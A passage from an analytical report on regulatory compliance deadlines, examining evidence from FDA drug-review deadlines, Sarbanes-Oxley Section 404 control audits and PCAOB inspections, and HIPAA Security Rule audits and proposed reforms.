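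Incentives also favor meeting the deadline, because a late review is obvious and soon penalized, while a bad approval may take years to discover. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx 5.9 months into a six-month deadline, and the drug stayed on the market for more than five years before it was withdrawn over safety. A longer review might not have prevented the approval. Carpenter himself said, in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, that nobody could point to a single case and say that "an extra two months would have made the difference."

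### Deadlines without a penalty

Regulators also hurry before dates that no law has set. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that about 15 percent of US drug approvals came in December, compared with the 8 percent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In a sample from the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, the share was 21 percent. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, and neither region showed a rise before the other's holiday. Cohen, Gurun and Li knew of no formal calendar-year quota at any of these agencies, and they think officials want to finish pending work before these dates.

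Drugs approved in the December rush had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but the US result held after the authors allowed for market size. They also checked whether companies were timing weak applications to come due in December. Drugs whose submission dates made them due that month had no more reports than others, which suggests that the extra reports came from the timing of the FDA's decision. This evidence is an advantage over the studies of formal deadlines, in which a case may reach the deadline because it is hard.

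Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the US and EU. Even the low figure is uncertain, because it counts every excess report of a death as a death caused by rushed review, and such reports record only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. On the other hand, many adverse effects go unreported. The evidence for bunching is much stronger. Cohen and colleagues cite similar surges in software sales, patent approvals, court decisions and federal spending, so bunching is not peculiar to drugs. Showing that the rushed work is also worse would require separate evidence in each field.

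### The value of a faster answer

The safety findings do not show that the 1992 law was a mistake. Average review times fell from 34 months to 16, according to BioPharma Dive, and for someone with a fatal illness, getting a drug 18 months sooner can matter more than a small added risk. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues add that if regulators are normally too cautious, some hurried approvals could help patients, though it would be odd to relax the standard only in December.

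The FDA could probably get some of the speed that deadlines bring without a rush at the end. Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring staff. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or taking a second look in January at drugs approved in the December surge. Shortly before the 2008 dispute, the FDA had relaxed its rule so that managers could miss a deadline if necessary, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

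### Auditors and firms

Like FDA reviewers, auditors judge evidence that somebody else has prepared and write up their conclusions last. A client will notice a late audit report but may never discover a weak one. It is therefore reasonable to expect auditors facing a deadline to cut short their final checks and spend less time wording exceptions, although the drug studies cannot be used to estimate by how much.

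Auditors may do worse under a compliance date than the FDA does under its deadlines. The FDA's deadlines are spread throughout the year because each depends on when the application was submitted, whereas a compliance date can send every client to the same auditors in the same few months. The FDA also loses little if it meets a deadline by turning an application back, while an auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client.

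The findings apply less clearly to firms that have to build or change something. A reviewer cannot begin until the application arrives, but a firm can start work when the law passes. FDA staff have also reviewed many drugs before, while a firm may be meeting a legal duty for the first time, so rushing could do more damage. The harm from rushing depends largely on whether anyone checks the result. Positive train control needed federal certification, so a rushed system still had to pass an outside check. If a law requires no such check, the work most at risk is whatever the firm leaves until last, such as testing or staff training.

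## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and audits of internal financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 of the Act requires US public companies to report on their own financial controls, and larger companies must also pay their auditor to check those controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed the deadline for small companies, and Congress eventually exempted them from the auditor's check, so researchers have been able to compare companies subject to the requirement with similar companies that were not.

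### What the law requires

An internal control is a step that prevents or catches errors and fraud in a company's accounts. Under Section 404(a), managers must assess each year whether these controls work and publish their conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the company must add its own opinion, called an attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, writes the detailed rules.

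Two-person approval of payments is a typical control. Without it, a clerk who enters suppliers' invoices into a company's payment software could invent a supplier and pay a friend, and the accounts would show a purchase that never happened. The company therefore sets the software to hold each payment until a second employee has compared the invoice with the order and the delivery record. An auditor first checks the control's design, for example whether anyone can both enter and approve the same payment. The auditor then examines a sample of past payments for evidence that the second employee checked them.

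A sample can miss a failure. If employees skip the check on 10 percent of payments, a random sample of 25 has about a 7 percent chance of including none of those payments (0.9²⁵). If they skip it on 2 percent, the chance is about 60 percent. An approver who clicks without reading also leaves the same log as one who checks the payment, so a single control can become symbolic compliance.

A **material weakness** is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors. A flaw can qualify even if no error has happened yet. Careless approval at the manufacturer would be a material weakness if enough money passed through the system and no later step, such as comparing the accounts with bank statements, was likely to catch a false payment.

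Section 404 is a process rule, and a company complies by filing a report on its controls, even if the report discloses a material weakness. Any pressure to repair the weakness comes mostly from investors, lenders and embarrassment. But managers assess their controls as of the last day of the fiscal year, so a company that finds a weakness in March and fixes it by December can report that its controls work. The annual date gives companies a reason to make real repairs, many of which do not appear in the published reports.

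### One date that held and one that never arrived

The SEC first set the date for larger companies at fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004, then moved it to 15 November. Larger companies were those with a public float (the market value of shares not owned by insiders) of at least 75 million dollars. Smaller companies were supposed to follow in April 2005. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) lists repeated postponements for them, the last in October 2009. They began publishing management's report for fiscal years ending from December 2007, but the attestation requirement in 404(b) never took effect for them, and the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from it in July 2010.

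That exemption covered about 60 percent of reporting companies. A small company that spent money in 2005 preparing for an audit of its controls could have avoided the expense by waiting, because the requirement never took effect for it. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with revenue below $100 million.

The postponements offer a rare chance to test the effect of the deadline date alone. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, so the same announcement gave some of them a longer delay than others. Ivy Zhang (2007), whose study the SEC summarises, found that small companies with the longer delay gained 1.3 percent in market value relative to those with the shorter one. For the median company in the sample, worth 22 million dollars, that is about 286,000 dollars, a plausible cost for a year's compliance.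 Among larger companies the difference was not significant. However, share prices reflect the savings investors expected and are little evidence of whether the extra time led to better controls.

### From checklists to the largest risks

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects auditors under the SEC's supervision. The board issued its first standard for auditing controls, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), in March 2004, eight months before the first affected year-ends. AS 2 required auditors to evaluate both the controls and management's process for assessing them. Auditors also had to follow transactions through every major process, gather most of the important evidence themselves, and repeat the work each year.

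Auditors risked criticism from a new inspectorate if they tested too little, and their clients paid for any unnecessary testing. Managers had no detailed guidance until 2007, so many designed their assessments to satisfy their auditors. Companies ended up documenting and testing hundreds of controls, including many whose failure could hardly have affected the accounts. Palmrose (2010), a former SEC official, recalled that Section 404 had become the standard example of costly new regulation and that the SEC was already trying to fix its implementation when she arrived.

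AS 5 replaced AS 2 in 2007. Auditors now begin with the financial statements, identify the accounts that could contain a material error, and work down to the controls that address that risk. At the manufacturer, they would test the approval of large supplier payments closely and might ignore petty cash. If a monthly comparison of spending with budgets is precise enough to expose a false payment, they can test individual approvals less. The new standard dropped the separate opinion on management's assessment and let auditors rely more on work by the company's staff.

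A 2011 study by SEC staff found that compliance costs then fell by a statistically significant amount. AS 5 may not account for the whole decline, because companies had by then finished much of the start-up work, and a survey of corporate insiders in 2008 and 2009 found that costs declined steadily with experience. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that smaller companies still paid proportionately more for the audit of controls under the new standard. Even so, the compliance date for large companies did not change when the standard did, so the date alone cannot explain why the early audits were so expensive.

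### How often companies disclosed their weaknesses

A report on internal controls is most useful if it warns investors before the accounts turn out to be wrong. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) tested whether reports gave this warning. They studied companies that had to restate (correct and reissue) their accounts and that, in hindsight, had material weaknesses in their controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4 percent had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and the share that gave a warning declined over time.

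Companies were less likely to disclose weaknesses in their controls if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor high fees for other services. They were more likely to disclose them if the auditor had put in more effort or if the auditor or management had recently changed. These patterns suggest that incentives matter as well as skill, although large companies are also more complicated to audit.

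The 32.4 percent figure does not apply to all companies with weak controls. A company that found and fixed its weakness early may never have needed to restate its accounts, so the sample contains many of Section 404's failures and few of its successes. Rice and Weber accept that their results may not carry over to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement, but they do show that an auditor's signature did not guarantee sound controls.

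Some of the first reports had to be amended within months. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that disclosed weaknesses only in amended reports for 2004 with 344 that disclosed them in their original reports. Larger companies, clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and companies that paid proportionately more for non-audit services were more likely to have needed an amendment. Haste in the first year may have contributed, but Rice and Weber found much the same factors over a longer period, when the effects of that haste should have faded.

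Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, or 20 percent, had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015), though not all of the other 525 necessarily had one to report. Companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized after restating, according to the American Accounting Association's summary. One likely reason is that managers who have admitted to a weakness cannot easily claim later that they knew nothing about it. If that is right, disclosure raised a company's expected penalty, when a disclosure law should lower it.

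### Whether controls improved afterwards

The SEC's figures for recent years show how long weaknesses last. In the table, large companies have a float of at least $700 million, and mid-sized companies have at least $75 million. Most companies in these two groups need an attestation, but the smallest companies do not.

| Company group | Reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | Of those with ineffective controls in 2024, share that had them all four years | Had to correct a material error in the accounts, 2021–2023 |
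|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5.2% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Mid-sized | 15.7% | 29.7% | 4.8% |
| Smallest | 41.8% | 69.1% | 5.4% |

(The last column leaves out newly listed companies with the five-year exemption from the mid-sized and smallest groups.)

Large companies usually fix a weakness within a few years of reporting it. Most of the smallest companies with ineffective controls in 2024 had reported them as ineffective for at least four years in a row, so publishing the problem was not enough to get it fixed. An auditor's attestation might not have helped either, because many small companies have too few accounting staff to separate duties. In the last column, the smallest companies correct material errors only slightly more often than mid-sized ones, even though they report ineffective controls more than twice as often. The SEC points out that many of the smallest companies have little or no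 revenue and so have simpler accounts.

Comparisons over time give a better idea of cause. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. After the smallest began publishing management's report, their risk of a material misstatement fell significantly more than that of slightly larger companies, which already had to provide both management's report and an auditor's opinion. The smallest companies may have had more room to improve, but the result suggests that management's report, the cheaper half of Section 404, had some effect even without an auditor's opinion.

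A 2009 study that the SEC cites looked at companies that had reported deficiencies in their internal controls and then received a clean opinion from their auditors. Their cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the announcement. Companies that repair their controls are often recovering in other ways too, so the opinion may not account for the whole fall.

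### What compliance cost, and what exempt companies saved

Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared small companies just above the $75 million threshold, which had to comply in 2004, with those just below it. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative, so managers were probably inflating their results less. But it also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies.

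According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Sequence Inc., average audit fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300 a year and discretionary accruals fell by $8.8 million. Discretionary accruals are the part of earnings that depends on managers' judgement, such as how many customers will fail to pay. An $8.8 million drop is very large for companies of this size, and the published abstract reports only that accruals fell, without the amount.

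Iliev's comparison covers the most expensive period, when AS 2 was new. The companies below the threshold would have to comply later, so the estimate mostly reflects the effect of complying earlier rather than the law's long-run effect. It also combines the effects of management's report and the auditor's attestation.

Some companies near the threshold tried to stay below it. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that they temporarily depressed their market value in the quarters that determined whether they had to comply, partly by reporting lower earnings, and that this was more common at firms with powerful chief executives. This weakens Iliev's comparison, but it is also evidence that managers thought compliance was expensive. Another study, cited by the SEC, found that companies clustered just below the threshold between 2003 and 2009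 but hardly did so from 2010 to 2015, which would make sense if compliance had become cheaper.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what exempt companies saved and lost between 2007 and 2014. They calculated the savings by comparing the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014 (freewritings.law, 2018). The estimated saving was about $73,000 a year for each exempt company, or $388 million in total. They estimated that operating performance was $719 million lower because companies did not fix weaknesses that an auditor would probably have exposed. They also estimated that undisclosed weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

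The two losses should not simply be added. When bad news is delayed, people who sell before it comes out gain at the expense of those who buy, so much of the 935 million moved between investors. The 719 million is closer to a real loss, but it depends on estimating which companies had unreported weaknesses, and badly run companies may perform poorly for other reasons.

The estimate of the savings is probably too low because it leaves out consultants and employees' time. Dividing the estimated harm of 719 million dollars by the same number of annual audits gives about 136,000 dollars per audit. If an attestation would have cost an exempt company more than that per year in total, the exemption saved more than it lost on this measure. In 2019 the SEC put the total cost at 210,000 dollars. So the exemption could have been worthwhile even if the paper's estimate of the harm is right.

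More recent fee figures lie between these estimates and Iliev's. GAO reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then generally levelled off.

### Inspecting the auditors

Companies pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a material weakness may offend a client. An experiment with pollution auditors in India tested this kind of conflict of interest directly. The PCAOB's inspections are meant to counter it. Inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose audits mainly by risk, and some at random, and check whether the work supports the auditor's opinion. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the inspections, so the inspectors do not depend on fees from the firms they inspect.

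The most serious published finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. An inspection is somewhat weaker than a backcheck because inspectors review the auditor's work and do not measure the company's accounts again. Criticisms of an audit firm's general quality controls stay confidential at first, but the PCAOB (2026) publishes them if the firm does not fix the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems by a deadline, whereas Section 404 only requires companies to disclose.

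The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures through 2024 come from *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025), and the 2025 figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four | Six largest firms | All inspected firms |
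|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | – | – |
| 2021 | 16% | – | – |
| 2022 | 26% | – | – |
| 2023 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | 12.5% | – |

Inspectors tend to select risky audits, so these rates probably overstate the problem among all audits. The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are, which makes the latest drop hard to interpret. EY's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent and then to 5 percent, which the firm attributes to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff.

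CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical of the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20 to 8 percent. Continuing the trend from 2022 would have brought the rate to about 17 percent, and the post puts the odds that chance produced the fall at 1 in 14,000. It also finds it strange that the board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025 but released them over nine weeks in 2026. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but the process is confidential and the post admits that this is speculation.

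Some of the improvement is probably real. It began with the 2024 inspections, before the board's leadership changed, and it includes the two smaller firms among the six. BDO's rate fell from 86 to 34 percent in two years and Grant Thornton's from 54 to 33. The size of the Big Four's latest improvement is more doubtful, because the inspectorate was changing at the same time.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant, and the board lost 9 percent of its budget and about 5 percent of its staff. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51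 to 37 in 2025 and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million.

The board is also loosening a standard for audit firms' own quality controls before the standard takes effect. In June 2026 it proposed to drop several requirements, including an outside evaluator for the largest firms, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved amendments in November and that the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

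### Better reporting or higher fees

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that financial reporting seems to have improved since the Act. It found only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement, and could not determine whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. The Act's effect is hard to isolate because stricter auditing, new accounting rules and the reaction to Enron came at about the same time.

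The 2011 staff study found that testing by auditors generally revealed deficiencies that managers had not disclosed. The best recent evidence conflicts with this. When the SEC exempted low-revenue companies in 2020, most of them stopped getting attestations. A 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen and colleagues, which the SEC summarises, found no significant difference afterwards between exempt companies and those that still had to comply, either in disclosed weaknesses or in the quality of the accounts. By 2020, AS 5 had been in force for 13 years and auditors already had to consider controls when planning an ordinary audit, so the separate opinion may have added less than in 2004.

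Up to 7 percent of exempt companies voluntarily bought an attestation between 2005 and 2011, and under 6 percent did in 2024. Most managers evidently think it is not worth the price. But they are poor judges, because an auditor who finds a weakness embarrasses them, while the benefit goes largely to shareholders.

This evidence is relevant to a rule the SEC proposed in May 2026, which would require attestations only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have been public for five years. The rule would exempt about 1,600 more companies, roughly 60 percent of those that now need an attestation. Managers would still have to publish their own assessment, according to Cooley's *SEC proposes simplified filer status rules and expanded disclosure accommodations* (2026). The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objects that scaled-back disclosure and no attestation would become the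 default for about 81 percent of domestic companies in the SEC's analysis, and he questions whether Congress gave the agency the power to do this. Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026) reports that accounting firms are trying to protect the more than $400 million in fees at stake.

Those fees come to about 250,000 dollars per newly exempt company. That would be about 0.33 percent of the float of a company with a float of 75 million dollars, and the case that Section 404(b) mainly raised fees is strong at that size. For a company with a float of 1 billion dollars, it is 0.025 percent. Suppose that a material error in the accounts costs the larger company 5 percent of its float, or 50 million dollars. The attestation would then cover its fee if it lowered the yearly chance of such an error by half a percentage point. Large companies now correct material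 errors at a rate of 1.6 percent a year and mid-sized ones at 4.8 percent, so an effect of that size is possible but far from certain. Most of the studies looked at much smaller companies or much earlier years, and the SEC concedes that past research may be a poor guide to its proposal's effects.

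## HIPAA and the security of US health records

Companies subject to Section 404 must publish an assessment of their controls every year. US hospitals, clinics and health insurers must also assess how well they protect patients' electronic records, but they keep the assessment on file, and most will never have to show it to anyone. This requirement comes from the Security Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Most organisations had to comply by April 2005, and small health plans had another year.

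That extra year gave similar organisations different deadlines under the same rule. Comparing them could have been a useful test, but there is little data because federal law did not require them to report data breaches until 2009. The better evidence comes from the years after the deadline, when the rule was in force and the regulator rarely checked compliance.

### Required and addressable safeguards

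The Security Rule is a process rule, and its central duty is a risk analysis. A small clinic, for example, would first list every place that holds its electronic patient records, such as its server, laptops, backup drive and billing company's systems. It would then consider what could go wrong in each place, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. The theft of a laptop, for instance, would do much more harm if the disk were not encrypted. The clinic must then reduce the risks it found to a "reasonable and appropriate" level.

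The rule also lists specific safeguards and labels each one "required" or "addressable". An organisation must put the required ones in place. Encryption is addressable. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), this means the clinic must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, and must encrypt if it is. Otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable.

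"Addressable" therefore doesn't mean optional, although HHS's advisory committee warned that many organisations treat it that way. The rule was made flexible because it covers both rural doctors and national insurers. But encryption is now built into most software, and HHS thinks most organisations should already be using it. A clinic that writes a memo instead of encrypting its laptops produces a compliance document but leaves the laptops as exposed as before.

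A court decision has made such cases harder to punish. HHS fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas about 4.3 million dollars after a thief took an unencrypted laptop and people working there lost two unencrypted USB drives. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the fine, partly because the centre had adopted a mechanism for encryption. Under this reading, which HHS disputes, an organisation could comply however badly its mechanism worked.

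### Templates, training and seals

Vendors sell most of what the rule requires on paper, including policy manuals, staff training and the risk analysis itself. The HIPAA Journal, for instance, is a news site that also sells courses. Its article *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports a change in the law on a page that advertises the site's training and links to a guide called "Become HIPAA Compliant". Training can prevent real mistakes, such as sending a patient's file to the wrong address. The "HIPAA compliant" seals that some vendors sell are more doubtful, because no regulator issues or recognises them. A seal is only as reliable as the seller's own checks, and some sellers in the related market for security reports have been accused of fabricating those reports.

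The HHS Office for Civil Rights saw some of these products when it audited organisations in 2016 and 2017. According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), organisations submitted template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Some wrongly assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied the whole rule. Others paid outside firms to manage or perform the risk analysis, and those firms frequently failed to meet the requirements.

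The last finding is the most troubling, because these buyers may have wanted a proper analysis, but a small clinic with no security staff has little chance of recognising a bad one.

### Paying providers for a statement

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which created subsidies for electronic health records. To qualify, hospitals and doctors had to show "meaningful use" of certified record software. Among other conditions, they had to conduct or review a security risk analysis, and they claimed the money partly on their own statement that they had done so.

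A provider could make this statement truthfully and still break the Security Rule. The subsidy's condition covered only records in the certified software, whereas the Security Rule covers every electronic patient record. If the clinic's receptionist also kept a spreadsheet of patients on a laptop, the provider could leave it out of the subsidy paperwork. Auditors later found that organisations commonly offered this paperwork as evidence that they managed their risks.

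The subsidy also did little to favour real security work over paperwork. In the decision rule from the first section, a payment *s* for attesting reduces the cost of the engineering and the cost of the artefact by the same amount, so it drops out of the comparison. Only *ps* remains, the chance that an inspector finds the gap multiplied by the payment the provider would have to return. If *p* is small, the main effect of the payment is that providers who had previously done nothing now produce a document. That may still have helped some of them, because a first risk analysis can reveal cheap fixes.

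### What the regulator's audits found

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, and the HITECH Act required periodic audits. In a pilot in 2011 and 2012, the office audited 115 organisations on site and found problems with both risk analysis and the measures that should follow from it. It examined the same problems again in a second round of 207 audits in 2016 and 2017. It reviewed documents remotely in that round, and organisations had ten business days to send them.

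The second round covered 166 providers, health plans and clearinghouses (which process claims data), chosen at random within categories. The regulator assigned 63 to a security audit and the other 103 to an audit of privacy and breach notices. It also audited 41 business associates, outside firms such as billing companies that handle records for these organisations. Auditors rated compliance with each duty from 1 to 5, and the table counts a rating of 1 or 2 as adequate.

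| Duty | Organisations audited | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice prominently online | 103 | 73% |
| Tell patients about a breach on time | 103 | 71% |
| Include the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 35% |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |
| Analyse security risks | 63 | 14% |
| Manage those risks | 63 | 6% |
| Analyse security risks (business associates) | 41 | 17% |
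| Manage those risks (business associates) | 41 | 12% |

(The first two rows include a few organisations that had no website or no breach to report.)

Only nine of the 63 organisations had an adequate risk analysis, and none received the top rating. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 25 percent, which is still very low more than a decade after the compliance date. Thirteen of the 63 gave no evidence of a serious attempt. Some organisations sent documents unrelated to security risks, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage.

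These results only partly fit the theory of symbolic compliance, which predicts good documents and poor practice, because most of these organisations lacked adequate documents too. An organisation that expects nobody to ask for the document can skip producing it too, whereas the decision rule assumed that a firm without it would certainly be in trouble. The duties that organisations met most often were simple ones, like putting a link on a website.

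Auditors looked at documents, so the 14 percent is not the share of organisations with secure systems. A clinic with good security would fail if its records were poor, while one with weak passwords might pass if its records were good. Some of the failures also resulted from misunderstandings. Of the 56 organisations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the request for documents.

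One small provider did improve its analyses, though. It sent an inadequate one from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a detailed one from 2015.

### Audits without consequences

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the second round of HIPAA audits in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). It found that the audits tested only eight of the 180 requirements in the regulator's audit protocol, and no single audit tested all eight. Only two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and neither concerned a physical or technical safeguard, such as a locked server room or encryption.

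The consequences of failing were also slight. The regulator identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, one of them about security. It did not require the others to fix anything. By June 2024 it had not begun another round, which it blamed on a lack of money.

The Office for Civil Rights replied that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance and that requiring corrections might discourage organisations from taking part. It also said that an organisation could choose to pay a fine instead of correcting a problem, and that it had asked Congress for power to seek court orders. The inspector general answered that paying a fine does not end the duty to comply. The regulator's point about money is fair, but its argument for voluntary audits is weaker. If an organisation can fail an audit without having to change anything,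 the audit provides information about the industry but very little pressure to improve.

In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General marked three of its four recommendations as implemented, including one to test physical and technical safeguards. It closed the fourth, which was to ensure that organisations correct the problems auditors find, as unimplemented.

Breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87 percent between 2016 and 2022. Weak enforcement may not have caused the rise, because criminals were also turning to ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. Either way, a risk analysis written in 2010 and never updated would have missed much of the later danger.

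### Did security spending prevent breaches?

Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson compared proactive security investments, which hospitals made before any breach, with reactive ones, which they made afterwards, in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014). They used data on 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009 and a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how strongly each kind of investment is linked to the rate of security failures over time.

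Proactive investments were associated with fewer breaches and were more cost-effective. The study also found that they prevented more breaches when they were voluntary than when they were made under outside regulatory pressure. This supports the worry that organisations under a mandate buy whatever satisfies it. But hospitals that invest early and voluntarily are probably better managed in other ways too. And because the Security Rule already applied throughout the industry, the study cannot show how many breaches there would have been without it.

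An earlier paper, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), suggests that the effect of compliance depends on the hospital. In its sample of 243 hospitals, compliance improved actual security where security operations were less developed but made no difference where they were well developed. This makes sense if a checklist mostly covers basic steps that strong organisations have already taken and weak ones have not. Mandates may therefore still be worthwhile even if they do little for the best hospitals.

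Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied symbolic compliance in hospitals more directly. They argued that hospitals that adopt security practices for appearances get less benefit from their spending on them. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same software and get different results, and a regulator that counted purchases would miss the difference.

The subsidy programme allows a test of attestation itself. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested to the programme's first stage with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. The results depended on the kind of breach:

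| Kind of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

The early rise in accidents may have come from staff learning new software, or from hospitals noticing mistakes they would once have missed. The later fall is encouraging, but attesting hospitals had also met the programme's standards for using electronic records. The study therefore measures the combined effect, and does not show that signing a statement about risk analysis makes records safer.

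### A missing second login step at Change Healthcare

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical claims and payments for much of the US health system. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) calls the attack the largest breach of health data in US history. The attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone.

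UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May 2024 that company policy required multi-factor authentication on systems open to the internet. But nobody had applied the policy to the portal that the attackers found. UnitedHealth had bought Change in 2022 and was still upgrading Change's older technology.

People often cite the breach as a reason to require multi-factor authentication by law. Such a law would have made the company's duty clearer, since the current rule requires organisations to verify who is logging in but does not specify a second factor. But a company that had not yet carried out its own policy might also have been late in complying with the law. Testing every remote login page would have been more likely to find the gap, and unlike a full risk analysis, the test gives a yes-or-no result that an outsider can check by repeating it.

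### The proposal to require specific controls

HHS published a proposal for stricter rules in January 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* lists the main changes. Organisations would have to encrypt patient data, use multi-factor authentication and divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. They would also have to have someone attempt a break-in every year (a penetration test) and obtain verification of their business associates' technical safeguards. Encryption would be expressly required, with limited exceptions, so organisations could no longer skip it by explaining in a memo why it was not reasonable.

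These changes would shift the rule from process towards specific, testable equipment. An inspector needs judgement to tell a good risk analysis from a bad one but can see whether a laptop is encrypted. Penetration testers would also look for weaknesses that nobody had thought to put in the rule.

The timetable drew heavy criticism. The final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and most of the duties would apply 180 days after that, so organisations would have about eight months. HHS argued that this was enough because most of the proposal only spelled out existing duties. That may be legally correct, but the regulator's own audits suggest that the work would be new to most organisations. Thousands of them would then need the same specialists during those eight months.

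*The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health record software, asks for at least 18 months for the larger changes. Applying multi-factor authentication to every piece of technology could mean replacing some of it. The group also wants organisations to concentrate on their riskiest systems, because a small practice may have no security staff. Commenters singled out HHS's estimate that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours, which is hard to believe for a serious audit of even a small clinic. The association put the total work for one software developer at more than 12,700 hours, or about six people working for a year, though that figure measures different tasks and the association's members would bear some of the cost.

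HHS expected the rule to cost about 9 billion dollars in the first year and 6 billion in each of the next four, according to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*. That comes to roughly 33 billion over five years. In December 2025, more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw the proposal.

A narrower objection is that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) argues that organisations would have to guess what complies, and suggests that the rule cite the government's health cybersecurity guidelines. But the main guidelines were last updated in 2023, so this would only help if HHS kept them current. The vagueness could also weaken the rule's main advantage, because inspectors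 need to know which encryption complies too.

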